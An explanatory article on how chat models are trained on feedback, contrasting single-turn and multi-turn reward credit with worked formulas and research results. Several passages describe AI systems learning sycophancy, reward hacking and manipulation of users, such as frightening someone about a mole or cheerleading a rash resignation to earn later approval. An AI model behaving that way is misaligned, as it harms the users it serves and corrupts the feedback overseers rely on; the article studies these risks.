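# Single-turn and multi-turn reward in training language models on user feedback

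## How chat models are trained on feedback

Chat models such as ChatGPT learn much of their behaviour from feedback. People, or a program that imitates their judgement, score the model's replies, and training then makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. In single-turn training, each reply gets credit only for its own score. In multi-turn training, a reply also gets credit for rewards that arrive after the user's later messages. The difference matters because a reply can change what the user later believes, wants and writes, and some researchers fear that a model rewarded for such changes will learn to manipulate people.

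### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A language model is first trained on a very large body of writing, which teaches it only to continue a text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which continues a half-sentence about the US president in 2006 with the right name, then adds senators, dates and stray website text. A model with further training names George W. Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. Part of that further training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare replies, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the chat model learns to produce replies that the second model scores highly.

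Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set the pattern at OpenAI in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired 40 contractors and first trained GPT-3 to imitate example answers to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used these rankings to train a reward model. The final stage, reinforcement learning, used 31,000 prompts. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's outputs to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The researchers cautioned that their procedure fitted the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and themselves.

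Suppose a user writes that she has finished her resignation letter and asks whether to send it tonight. The model being trained, called the policy, assigns a probability to each possible reply given the conversation so far. The training software draws replies at random according to those probabilities, so the same message can produce different replies. Here it draws four. The first suggests sleeping on it and asks whether she has another job lined up. The second lists the usual arguments for and against resigning. The third tells her she is brave and should send the letter. The fourth declines to discuss employment matters.

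Each of these needs a score, and nobody can supply them all by hand. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, drew 512 replies at each of 200 training steps, more than 100,000 in a single run. So people judge a smaller set of replies beforehand, usually in pairs, and developers fit a reward model to those judgements. This is typically a language model that outputs one number, the score, where an ordinary one outputs text. The usual way of tying scores to choices comes from the statistics of paired comparisons and carries the names of Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952:

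P(a preferred to b | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

Here x is the conversation so far, a and b are two replies to it, r is the reward model's score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Fitting the reward model means adjusting r until the formula gives high probability to the choices people made. If the two scores are equal, the formula gives each reply a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring reply has a 73% chance if it leads by one point and an 88% chance if it leads by two.

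Only the gap between the two scores enters the formula. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 3 means nothing until one knows what other replies to the same message scored. Training therefore works with a relative quantity, the advantage. In the version that Baldo and colleagues use, a reply's advantage is its score minus the average score of its group, the group being all the replies drawn for one prompt. With invented scores for the resignation example, the average is (3 + 2 + 1 − 2) / 4 = 1:

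| Reply | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep on it; is there another job? | 3 | +2 |
| Arguments for and against | 2 | +1 |
| You are brave, press send | 1 | 0 |
| Declines to discuss it | −2 | −3 |

The update then changes the policy's parameters to make replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage (the next section gives the formula). It therefore reinforces replies that score better than the policy's other attempts. The cheerleading reply has an advantage of zero, so the update doesn't push its probability up or down. If the other three draws had all been refusals at −2, the group average would have been −1.25, and the same reply with the same score would have had an advantage of +2.25.

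Baldo and colleagues draw 16 replies per prompt, and the original form of their algorithm also divides the advantage by the spread of the group's scores. Proximal policy optimization, an older algorithm, trains an extra model to estimate the average. Most developers also add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates the judgments of the people whose feedback trained it, and hard optimization exposes its errors. When Baldo and colleagues trained a counselling model on reward-model scores alone, the share of its replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. The reward kept climbing while marks on a separate test of counselling quality rose and then fell, a pattern researchers call reward hacking.

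### Annotators and users

So far the judgements have come from annotators, whom a developer pays to judge replies. Annotators work from written instructions, and the policy usually has no information about them. They are expensive. Lambert describes a smaller contract as costing about $500,000, with data arriving in weekly batches over about six weeks.

User feedback comes from the person the model is talking to. The familiar form is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply, and some products show two replies side by side and ask which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists other signals that a company can collect without asking users: whether they continue the conversation, the tone of their next message, and whether they come back the next day. Han and colleagues, who work at Meta, chose as their signal the heart emoji that users of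 the company's assistant can attach to a message.

Users normally give a heart or a thumb to a single reply, because they saw only one, so the pairwise formula doesn't apply directly. Han and colleagues instead trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a given reply would receive a heart. This model can score all the replies in a group, including those no user saw. Other algorithms skip the reward model and train the policy directly on thumbs up and thumbs down. Williams, Carroll and colleagues built on one of these, Kahneman-Tversky optimization, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024).

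Williams and colleagues give three reasons a company would want this messier data: it costs the provider nothing, it serves the provider's commercial interest in satisfied and frequent users, and it could produce a model that suits each user's tastes. The data is also plentiful. Only about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's assistant received a heart, yet Han and colleagues collected 100,000 hearted messages (within a training set of a million examples), which at that rate implies roughly 100 million messages. They also found that new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. Product teams look for correlations like this, but it may only mean that people who already like the product do both.

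Han and colleagues also argue that annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not share the priorities of the people who use the product. Ouyang and colleagues had noted this limitation in their own method, and it is a fair reason to listen to users. Companies have acted on it, generally by adding user feedback to other rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers among the factors in its rewards. It also reports that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which the company withdrew within days, had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

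Having users rather than annotators judge replies can change which reply wins. An annotator reads the resignation exchange as a stranger, with guidelines, and plausibly prefers the advice to sleep on it. The user, who has spent the evening writing the letter, may well give a sincere thumbs-up to the reply that calls her brave, and a reward model fitted to many users in her position would rank that reply highest in the group. Her earlier messages are also part of the policy's input, so training can produce one kind of reply for people who write as she does and another for everyone else. The policy can exploit annotators' tastes too, but it has much less information for telling one annotator from another.

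The two sources are not fully distinct. In an early annotation interface at Anthropic, the same person wrote the messages and chose between two replies to them. Lambert notes that whether one person should do both jobs is an open question, which he credits to John Schulman, one of Ouyang's co-authors. The worry is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering someone at the expense of the truth or of that person's interests. People are apt to reward it when they are the ones being flattered.

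### Multi-turn prompts and multi-turn credit

Training is usually single-turn, even though most real conversations run to several turns and the training data contains many long ones.

Suppose the resignation question came at the end of a conversation that had already run for nine turns. The policy and the reward model both take all nine turns as input, but the reward model scores only the tenth reply, and the update makes only that reply more or less likely. Lambert describes the common practice of treating everything before the reply as a "single prompt". A long conversation can supply one such prompt for each reply in it, but no reply gets credit for what came after. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes the same conversion, in which the earlier exchanges become one large context and training optimizes only the last reply. The heart-predicting reward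 model at Meta takes up to ten turns of history as input and scores one message. In each case, the episode ends once the reply is scored, and the next prompt comes from a dataset regardless of what the policy wrote.

(Gao and colleagues object to this on grounds of quality. The earlier replies in such a dataset come from some other model, so the policy practises on conversations unlike the ones its own replies would lead to.)

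Training is multi-turn when a reply gets credit for the scores of later turns as well as its own. The resignation conversation, extended by one turn and again with invented numbers, shows the difference. After the advice to sleep on it, the user comes back in the morning, a little flat, with a practical question about notice periods, and the model's answer scores 1. After the cheerleading reply, she sends the letter and comes back elated, and the model's next answer scores 5. Single-turn training still counts 3 for the cautious reply and 1 for the cheerleading one. Adding up both turns gives 4 and 6, so the cheerleading reply now ranks higher. The prompt, the replies and the reward model are the same as before, and the extra points come entirely from how the first reply affected the user.

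Baldo and colleagues ran their counselling experiment with both single-turn and multi-turn reward. In the single-turn version, the policy wrote one reply to a conversation history from the dataset. In the multi-turn version, a user simulator (a language model that plays the user) wrote the patient's next message, and the exchange continued for up to four replies. The reward was the average of the replies' scores, and one advantage computed from that average applied to all of them, so the last reply's score also affected the update for the first.

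Conversely, training can be multi-turn even when the policy writes only one reply at a time. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) trains on single replies, with standard single-turn software and no simulated user. Its reward model, however, has learned from logs of complete conversations to predict all the reward still to come after a given reply, so each reply earns credit for its expected effect on the rest of the conversation. Whether training is single-turn or multi-turn therefore depends on which later rewards count toward a reply's score, not on the length of the prompt or the number of replies the policy writes in a row.

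By that test, most RLHF is single-turn. Jiang and colleagues say this of the widely used tools, and Baldo and colleagues say it of the way developers typically train policies. The case for multi-turn reward is mainly that it could make models more useful. According to *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024), feedback on a whole conversation can capture long-term effects of a reply that are not apparent when it is written. For example, a clarifying question may look like a poor answer but still save the user ten minutes.

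But giving a reply credit for later feedback, which would reinforce a good clarifying question, would also reinforce leaving the user elated, dependent or misinformed if that made her later feedback warmer. Single-turn training removes this credit in both cases. That might stop a model from learning to manipulate users, since the cheerleading reply in the example above led because of points from the second turn. But a reply can also influence the user's immediate rating of it. If she does the scoring, "you are brave, press send" may get a thumbs-up before there is any later turn. Williams and colleagues, whose models learned to deceive and manipulate simulated users, used some settings with several turns and some in which the model replied only once.

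## What single-turn training leaves out

In single-turn training, unlike training on whole conversations, a reply gets no credit for later rewards, and the policy's replies don't affect which conversations it practises on. Both differences appear in the policy gradient, the formula for the update. The fear of manipulation mostly concerns the first difference.

### A conversation as a series of decisions

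Jiang et al. and Gao et al. both describe a conversation as a Markov decision process, the standard reinforcement learning model of an agent that acts repeatedly in a changing situation. At turn t, the state sₜ is the whole history through the user's latest message. The action aₜ is the model's complete reply, which receives a reward rₜ. The user then writes a new message uₜ₊₁, and the next state is the old history followed by the reply and the new message.

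The developer controls every part of this except the user's message. P(uₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) is the probability that the user writes message uₜ₊₁ after reply aₜ in state sₜ. A reply affects the rest of the conversation through these probabilities, which nobody knows. The policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each reply, and training adjusts its parameters θ. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on reward one turn later.

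(Gao and colleagues use a single reward for the finished conversation. That is the special case in which every reward before the last is zero.)

### The two gradients

A conversation of n turns has this probability:

P(u₁) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(u₂ | s₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · … · π(aₙ | sₙ)

Training on whole conversations is meant to raise J, the average of r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ over the conversations the policy would have. Each update moves the parameters a small step along the gradient ∇J, the direction in which J rises fastest.

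J is a sum over all possible conversations, each contributing its probability times its total reward. Changing θ changes only the probabilities. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so ∇J is again an average over conversations, this time of the total reward times the gradient of the log-probability. Taking the logarithm turns the long product into a sum, and the user's terms in that sum don't contain θ, so they drop out:

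∇J = E[ (r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ) · (∇log π(a₁ | s₁) + … + ∇log π(aₙ | sₙ)) ]

E means the average over conversations, and ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction that makes reply aₜ more likely. A reply cannot affect rewards that came before it, and the products that pair a reply with earlier rewards average out to zero. That leaves

∇J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ · ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Q(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where Q(sₜ, aₜ) is the average of rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … when the model gives reply aₜ and the current policy writes all the replies after it. This is the policy gradient theorem, which Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved for decision processes in general.

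Single-turn training scores one reply to each history in a fixed dataset, so the quantity to raise is the average of r(s, a). The same steps give a shorter result:

∇J₁ = E[ ∇log π(a | s) · r(s, a) ]

| | Whole conversations | Single-turn, fixed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| What multiplies ∇log π | Q: this reward plus discounted later rewards | r: this reward only |
| Where the histories come from | The current policy's own conversations | A dataset collected beforehand |

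In both formulas, subtracting the average score of a group of replies from the multiplier makes the update less noisy without changing its average direction. When the multiplier is r, the result is the advantage from the resignation example, where each of the four replies contributes its advantage times ∇log π to the update.

Ouyang and colleagues call their single-turn setup a "bandit environment", after the slot machine, where one pull doesn't affect the next. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out an earlier version of the model, so the policy being trained had no influence on what they wrote. Gao and colleagues call the resulting mismatch between training and use "covariate shift".

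Only credit for later rewards can make a policy favour a reply because of what the user will write next. Training on its own conversations changes what the policy gets practice on, but doesn't give it that incentive. Sutton and colleagues point out that their formula contains no term for how a change in the policy changes the distribution of states, so the whole incentive to bring about one history rather than another is inside Q.

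Single-turn training can go partway toward multi-turn training by having the policy practise on its own conversations while still crediting each reply only for its immediate reward. A company that keeps collecting thumbs-up and thumbs-down data on its newest model is doing something close to this. This kind of training is less well behaved than training on fixed prompts. Nota and Thomas (2019) proved in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that the update need not be the gradient of any function, so there may be no quantity that training increases.

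Their proof is easy to adapt to chat. Suppose the first reply earns no reward but determines whether the user writes again, and the second reply, if there is one, can earn a point. If each reply is credited only with its immediate reward, training never changes the parameter that controls the first reply. If the average update were the gradient of some objective, that objective could not depend on this parameter. But the average update to the second reply does depend on it, because the first reply determines how often there is a second turn. The average update is therefore not the gradient of any objective.

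Nota and Thomas also built a case in which the update leads to the worst possible policy. One parameter sets how often the agent picks a certain option at every step. The option gains 2 points at the first step and loses 4 at the second, but choosing it at the second step also leads to a final reward that far outweighs the loss. Crediting each choice only with its immediate reward gives a net of −2, so the update drives the option's probability towards zero. The resulting policy earns −99, while always choosing the option would earn 99. According to *Classical Policy Gradient* (2019), updates of this kind don't properly account for how changing the policy changes the states it reaches. A language model also uses the same parameters at every turn, but nothing suggests that ordinary chat data resembles this contrived example.

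(Setting γ to 0 in the formula for ∇J doesn't quite give single-turn training. The outer factor γᵗ⁻¹ would then be zero for every turn after the first, and the model would learn only from its opening replies. Common implementations leave the outer factor out, and Nota and Thomas found that only one of eight papers behind popular algorithms acknowledged this. Calling single-turn training "γ = 0" refers to the discounting inside Q.)

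### Credit without a model of the user

The derivation didn't differentiate the user's behaviour, because the terms for the user's messages don't contain θ and dropped out, leaving only the probabilities of the replies. So when researchers speak of a path from a reply through the user to a later reward, they mean credit that training assigns by sampling. The model replies, the user answers, the conversation continues, and the software uses the rewards that follow to adjust the probability of that reply.

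In *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) compare this sampling method with differentiating through the process. Differentiating requires knowing how a tiny change in the input changes the outcome, while sampling requires only observed outcomes. Sampling works even when the process is discontinuous or unknown, both of which are true of a person's responses.

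Rewards based on later turns are usually noisy. The same reply can get a cheerful answer from one user and silence from another, so it takes many samples to separate the reply's effect from chance. Training also can't credit a reply that would earn the user's approval three turns later until the policy happens to write it and the conversation runs long enough to show the result.

### A reply that pays off one turn later

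Suppose that the policy can answer a message with reply A or reply B. Reply A earns 0.7 and leads to a user message whose best answer earns 0.5. Reply B earns 0.6 and leads to a message whose best answer earns 0.9. If the model gives the best answer at the second turn, then Q is 0.7 + 0.5γ for A and 0.6 + 0.9γ for B:

| γ | A | B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.60 | A |
| 0.25 | 0.825 | 0.825 | Equal |
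| 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.05 | B |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.50 | B |

Let p be the probability of B, given by applying the σ function from the reward-model formula to a single parameter. The gradient is then p(1 − p) times the gap between the two values of Q, or p(1 − p)(0.4γ − 0.1). If the policy starts at p = 0.5, the gradient is −0.025 in single-turn training, which lowers p, and 0.075 in two-turn training with γ = 1, which raises it. The sign changes at γ = 0.25, where B's discounted gain at the second turn, 0.4γ, equals the 0.1 it loses at the first.

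The assumption about best answers matters because Q depends on what the policy would actually write next. If the policy can currently earn only 0.5 after either reply, B totals 1.1 and A totals 1.2, so two-turn training also favours A. B's total exceeds 1.2 once the policy can earn more than 0.6 after B. A policy trained only on old conversations in which an earlier model always gave reply A may never have learned to earn that much after B.

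*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) examines how models handle ambiguous questions. Given a question about "football", for example, GPT-4 and Gemini each assumed one meaning of the word without asking which the user intended. Zhang and colleagues suspect that annotators who see one turn at a time prefer a complete answer based on an assumption to a clarifying question, because the question looks unfinished. So they simulated several users per question, each with a different correct answer in mind, and had these users respond to the clarifying question. They then ranked the first replies by how often the final answer was the one the user wanted, with ties going to the direct answer. Training three small open models on these rankings improved the accuracy score by 4–5% over training on ordinary single-turn preferences.

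The same numbers also fit a case of manipulation, in which a user asks about a mole on her arm. Reply A says that the mole sounds harmless and lists the changes to watch for. Reply B hints that it could be serious and offers to go through it with her. She likes B slightly less, but she writes back frightened, and the reply that reassures her gets a reward of 0.9. The states, probabilities and rewards do not distinguish this conversation from the one about football.

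*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) includes two examples in which influencing a user increases total reward only over horizons longer than two steps. In one, an AI system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. In the other, an AI personal trainer nudges a tired user into an energetic state. Most people would object to the first system, but many would want the second. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure alone may not determine which behaviour is best. They also compare eight formal objectives for people whose preferences change, and find that each one either risks rewarding undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful.

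The football and mole cases differ in where the later reward comes from. Zhang and colleagues checked the final answer against one already on record, so a model couldn't raise its reward by changing how a user felt. In the mole example, the reward is the user's approval, which the first reply has already changed. Single-turn training leaves out the 0.9 in both cases.

### Effects that stay in the gradient

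In single-turn training, the reward r(s, a) still depends on a person's reaction to the reply. A rater reads the reply before scoring it, and any effect it has on the rater's mood, beliefs or confidence can change the score. Carroll and colleagues note that RLHF may lead a model to persuade annotators by flattering them, using an authoritative tone or leaving information out. These effects occur within one turn, so the reply gets full credit for any reward they produce.

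A reward model trained on annotators' choices carries their weaknesses into training. With user feedback, the rater is the person the reply addresses. If the developer computes the reward from the user's next message, the reward also depends on how the reply affects that message.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, distinguish two kinds of reward hacking by the number of actions involved. A single-step hack, such as sycophancy, is one undesired action that earns a high reward. A multi-step hack needs at least two actions that achieve the high return only together. Their training method optimizes only the immediate reward of each action. It targets multi-step hacks, and they say it cannot fix sycophancy. They also show that a model trained this way still has an incentive to influence whoever rates its current action.

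Single-turn training can still teach a model to tailor its replies to what each user has already written. Carroll and colleagues describe such a model as inferring something about the user's state of mind and adjusting its reply to get approval within a single step.

Single-turn training removes the credit for a reply's later effects, but it doesn't penalize the reply for causing them. In the mole example, the frightening reply loses because its immediate reward is 0.1 lower than the reassuring reply's. If the two rewards were equal, single-turn training would not favor either reply. If the frightening reply earned slightly more, training would reinforce it, and the model would frighten users as a side effect. Clickbait is the familiar example from recommender systems. Carroll and colleagues show that recommending it can be the best choice over a horizon of one step but a poor choice over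 a longer one, because users come to distrust the recommendations.

### Short-sighted training and planning

Researchers call training myopic when it optimizes each action only for its immediate reward. The term describes how training assigns credit, not whether the resulting model can or does plan.

A single reply leaves plenty of room for planning. It may run to thousands of tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time), and the score comes at the end, so early tokens get credit for how the whole reply turns out. A model can win the reader's trust in the opening and make a doubtful claim six paragraphs later, all within what this framework treats as a single action.

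Farquhar and colleagues say that myopically trained agents can still have policies that work over many turns, just as language models that learn only to predict the next token can write coherent paragraphs. Before single-turn training begins, a chat model has also learned from a great deal of human writing, in which people scheme and persuade. Developers may have given it a character that pursues some aim over many turns. Myopic training gives the model no reward for such behaviour, but may not erase it.

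Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tested a related question about individual tokens. A model can use its internal calculations at one token when it predicts later ones, and ordinary training adjusts those calculations partly to improve the later predictions. Wu and colleagues compared ordinary training with a version that adjusted the calculations at each token only to improve the prediction at that token.

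Wu and colleagues first used an artificial task in which the model had to process each number as it arrived to have the result ready later. A model trained the ordinary way learned to do this. The short-sighted model did little better than one that always outputs zero, and in one setting it did no better. On natural language, the gap between the two kinds of training was small for models the size of GPT-2. Their explanation is that the calculations most useful for predicting the next word are largely the ones that help with later words too. The gap grew with model size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

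The artificial task supports the hope behind single-turn training that a model may not learn preparation with no immediate use if it gets no credit for later results. The language results show how limited that protection can be, because the model still learns preparation that is also useful immediately. Both results concern tokens within a text, so they apply to turns with a user only by analogy, but something similar might happen there. A model that learns to work out what a user wants to hear, because this raises the score of its current reply, could also use that skill to steer her over the next ten turns.

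Conversely, multi-turn training can produce behaviour that looks far-sighted in a model that does no planning. In the example with replies A and B, the update makes B more likely because sampled conversations containing B scored higher. The policy doesn't need to predict the user's next message for this to happen, just as a shop assistant can pick up the habit of offering a chair without working out that seated customers buy more. A transcript in which a model gradually wins over a user therefore doesn't show that its training gave credit across turns. Later rewards can also indirectly affect nominally single-turn training.

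## How multi-turn training credits a reply for later messages

In the multi-turn gradient, the multiplier on each reply is Q, the average reward from that reply onward. Q is unknown for real conversations, so every multi-turn method must estimate it. A method can use the score of one finished conversation, compare two conversations, average several short continuations, or train a model to predict the remaining reward.

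### One score for every reply

The crudest method gives every reply in a conversation the conversation's final score. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model this way on grade-school maths problems. When the model got a problem wrong, the software sent a fixed user message telling it to reflect and try again. If the last answer was correct, the reward was 1, and the update reinforced every reply in the conversation, including the wrong ones.

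Averaging over many conversations partly corrects for the reinforcement of wrong answers, because a correct first answer always receives a reward of 1, while a wrong one receives it only if a later attempt succeeds. But the difference can be small. If retries succeed 90% of the time, a wrong first answer has a Q of 0.9, so training only weakly favors getting the problem right at once. One variant therefore gives a correct answer at turn t a reward of 1/log₂(t + 1), which is 1 at the first turn, 0.63 at the second and 0.5 at the third.

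Baldo and colleagues also gave every reply in a conversation the same score in their counselling experiment. This method needs no extra model, but it doesn't distinguish good replies from bad ones within a conversation. A poor third reply lowers the score of a good opening, and this error averages out only over enough other conversations.

### Comparing two conversations

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* uses preferences between whole conversations. For each starting prompt, the policy holds two conversations with a simulated partner. A preference model, trained beforehand on a judge's choices, estimates the probability that the judge would prefer the first conversation, and this probability is the final reward. Another model estimates the expected reward from each point in the conversation. A reply's advantage is the final reward minus that estimate.

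In its idealized form, the update sets the new probability of reply a in state s in proportion to

μ(a | s)^(αη) · π(a | s)^(1−αη) · e^(ηQ(s, a))

Here μ is the model before this training, η is the step size and α sets how strongly the policy is pulled back towards μ. Q is the average chance that a conversation containing this reply beats one by the current policy, less a penalty for drifting from μ. As the policy improves, so does its opponent, which becomes harder to beat. The researchers prove that the idealized process converges to a policy that no other policy beats, once the drift penalty is counted.

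The researchers tested a practical version of the method on a simulated teacher, which had to find out whether a student learned best through discussion, lectures or practical work. Gemini Ultra, a Google model, supplied the preferences instead of people. With 3-billion-parameter models, Gemini preferred the new method's conversations to those of single-turn RLHF more than 90% of the time. Some of that advantage comes from the pairwise method itself, since ordinary RLHF with a score for the whole conversation beat its single-turn counterpart 82% of the time at that size. With 770-million-parameter models, it did so only 55% of the time.

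Another baseline used a single-turn algorithm but let the judge see how the conversation would continue after each of two replies. It still lost to multi-turn RLHF in 59% of comparisons. One explanation the researchers give is that the judge's estimates go out of date as training changes the policy, because they are based on how the old policy would continue the conversation.

REFUEL, a method from Gao and colleagues, also compares two conversations, but these share a beginning. The policy first completes a conversation with a simulated user. The software then returns to a randomly chosen turn, has the policy write a different reply and lets the conversation run to the same length. A reward model scores both conversations. Because they are identical up to the chosen turn, the difference between their scores, R − R′, is an unbiased estimate of the difference in Q between the two replies.

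The update fits the policy to this difference by regression, minimizing the average of

( (1/η) · [ ln(π(a | s) / π_old(a | s)) − ln(π(a′ | s) / π_old(a′ | s)) ] − (R − R′) )²

The square bracket measures how much the update has shifted the odds of reply a against reply a′. If the first conversation scored 2 points more and η is 0.5, the target for the bracket is 1, which means multiplying those odds by about 2.7. The score difference from a single pair is noisy, but over many pairs the regression moves towards the average difference. The regression also doesn't need a second model to estimate Q.

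The test used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with a 70-billion-parameter one playing the user for up to five turns. GPT-4 compared the results with those of the untrained model on 500 prompts. Because Gao and colleagues also ran the same regression in other configurations, their results separate credit for later turns from practice on the policy's own conversations. The table shows the win rate averaged over five turns:

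| Earlier turns come from | Training on the last reply only | Training on any reply, with credit for the final result |
|---|---|---|
| A dataset | 51.5% | 54.2% |
| The policy's own conversations | 54.2% | 56.6% |

Each change adds two to three points, which is small given that the sampling error on a single win rate from 500 prompts is about two points. The models in the left-hand column were also trained only on last replies, so part of the gain may come from training on earlier replies at all. The much larger 70-billion-parameter model did better on average, at 61.2%, although REFUEL's model overtook it at the fourth and fifth turns.

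A second experiment took the user's questions from existing datasets, so the model's replies couldn't change them. REFUEL still did better than training on the last reply of the policy's own conversations, winning 79.6% of comparisons versus 73.4% on one dataset and 82.8% versus 80.2% on the other. Some of the benefit of multi-turn credit therefore doesn't come from influencing what the user writes. An early reply also stays in the history that the model builds on, so a muddled explanation at turn two can make the reply at turn four worse whatever the user asks.

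### Looking ahead from one reply

A developer can also score each reply separately, by sampling what might happen next. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, continue the conversation three times from each candidate reply, for at most two further turns, and average the results. GPT-4o-mini plays a user who has a goal, such as a particular article, but asks for it vaguely. The score of a continued conversation is

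task success − min(λ × length, 1) + interactivity

Task success is judged by comparing the result with the recorded goal, λ sets the penalty for text the user has to read and write, and a language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. The candidate replies are ranked by their averages, and a standard algorithm then makes higher-ranked replies more likely relative to lower-ranked ones. Another version uses the average directly as the reward for proximal policy optimization.

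One of their examples shows why developers want to credit a reply for later messages. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. Reply A provides the function at once, but the code also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't request. Reply B is a question about which kind of splitting the user wants. A judge who rates immediate helpfulness prefers A because it looks more complete. Scoring the immediate result gives both replies zero for the task, since A's code is wrong and B contains no code. With two turns of look-ahead, B scores much higher because the user's answer leads to correct code.

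The trained model passed 13% of coding tasks and answered 16.5% of maths problems correctly, compared with 11% and 12.5% for the same 8-billion-parameter model prompted to ask questions. Wu and colleagues report an average improvement of 18.5% in task performance, but this is relative to low starting scores. They tested look-ahead more directly by varying only the reward used in training. On document writing, rewards that took into account the next one to three turns led to better documents, shorter conversations and higher interactivity than rewards for the immediate reply.

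The model also asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions in a question-answering test it had not trained on, up from 16% before training. But it answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%, so some users would face questions they didn't need.

Wu and colleagues also had 201 online workers each write a document over at least eight turns with one of three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and people spent 10.4% less time. One user of the original model complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything." None of the three assistants had received the same training without look-ahead, so the study supports the training method as a whole but doesn't isolate the effect of multi-turn credit.

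A model can't easily earn most of this reward by influencing the user's feelings, because the goal is fixed in advance, as the correct answers were in Zhang and colleagues' football example. The interactivity rating isn't tied to a fixed goal, so a model could raise it by being engaging without being useful.

### A prediction as the score

All of these methods need a real or simulated user to respond during training. Real people can't answer the thousands of replies that a training loop generates, and good simulators are hard to build. Companies more commonly deploy a model for some days or weeks, log the conversations, retrain the model, and deploy it again. Jiang and colleagues designed Iterative Policy Optimization (IterPO) for this process. Each round of IterPO has four steps.

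1. The current policy talks to users, and the company records each conversation and its outcome, such as a resolved complaint or a purchase.
2. For every reply in the log, the software adds up the discounted reward from that reply to the end of the conversation.
3. A reward model learns to predict this sum from the history and the reply, by ordinary supervised training.
4. Standard single-turn software draws a group of replies to each logged history, scores them with the reward model and reinforces those above the group average.

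The score in the fourth step is therefore a learned estimate of Q, which is how well the rest of the conversation will go if the model gives this reply and the old policy writes the later ones. This makes IterPO a multi-turn method, even though each update uses only one history, one reply and one score.

A seller lists an item at $40 and agrees on $32 in the third reply. The reward is the sale price divided by the list price, 0.8, and is given only when the sale is made. With γ = 0.9, the reward model learns to predict 0.648 for the first reply, 0.72 for the second and 0.8 for the third. With γ = 0, it learns to predict 0, 0 and 0.8. The rest of the procedure can stay the same, including the software for the fourth step, so telling the two cases apart requires checking what the reward model learned to predict.

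Improving one reply at a time can improve the whole conversation. Suppose that in every state, the new policy's replies have an average Q, computed for the old policy, at least as high as that of the old policy's own replies. If the new policy writes only the next reply and the old policy writes the rest, the expected total reward can't fall. If the new policy writes the next two replies, the total still can't fall, because the new policy also does at least as well on the second reply as the old policy would have. The same argument extends to every later reply. Jiang and colleagues prove the result formally and also bound the damage from errors in estimating Q. If the estimates are off by at most ε, the new policy can be worse by up to 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 20ε at γ = 0.9, even when the optimization is perfect.

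The experiments used six simulated negotiations, with a 7-billion-parameter model on each side and four rounds of 400 conversations. Jiang and colleagues ran the same pipeline with γ = 0 as a comparison. The table gives the average discounted reward on new scenarios, using each method's best round:

| Negotiation | Before training | γ = 0 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling an item | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
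| Splitting a sum of money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Agreeing on a job offer | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Settling five project issues | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Training without credit for later turns produces most of the gain in the first two tasks and all of it in the fourth. Future credit matters more in three of the tasks that involve trading several things, where asking about the other side's priorities can help in later turns. In the sales task, IterPO's seller came to settle after one exchange on average, so there were almost no later turns to credit.

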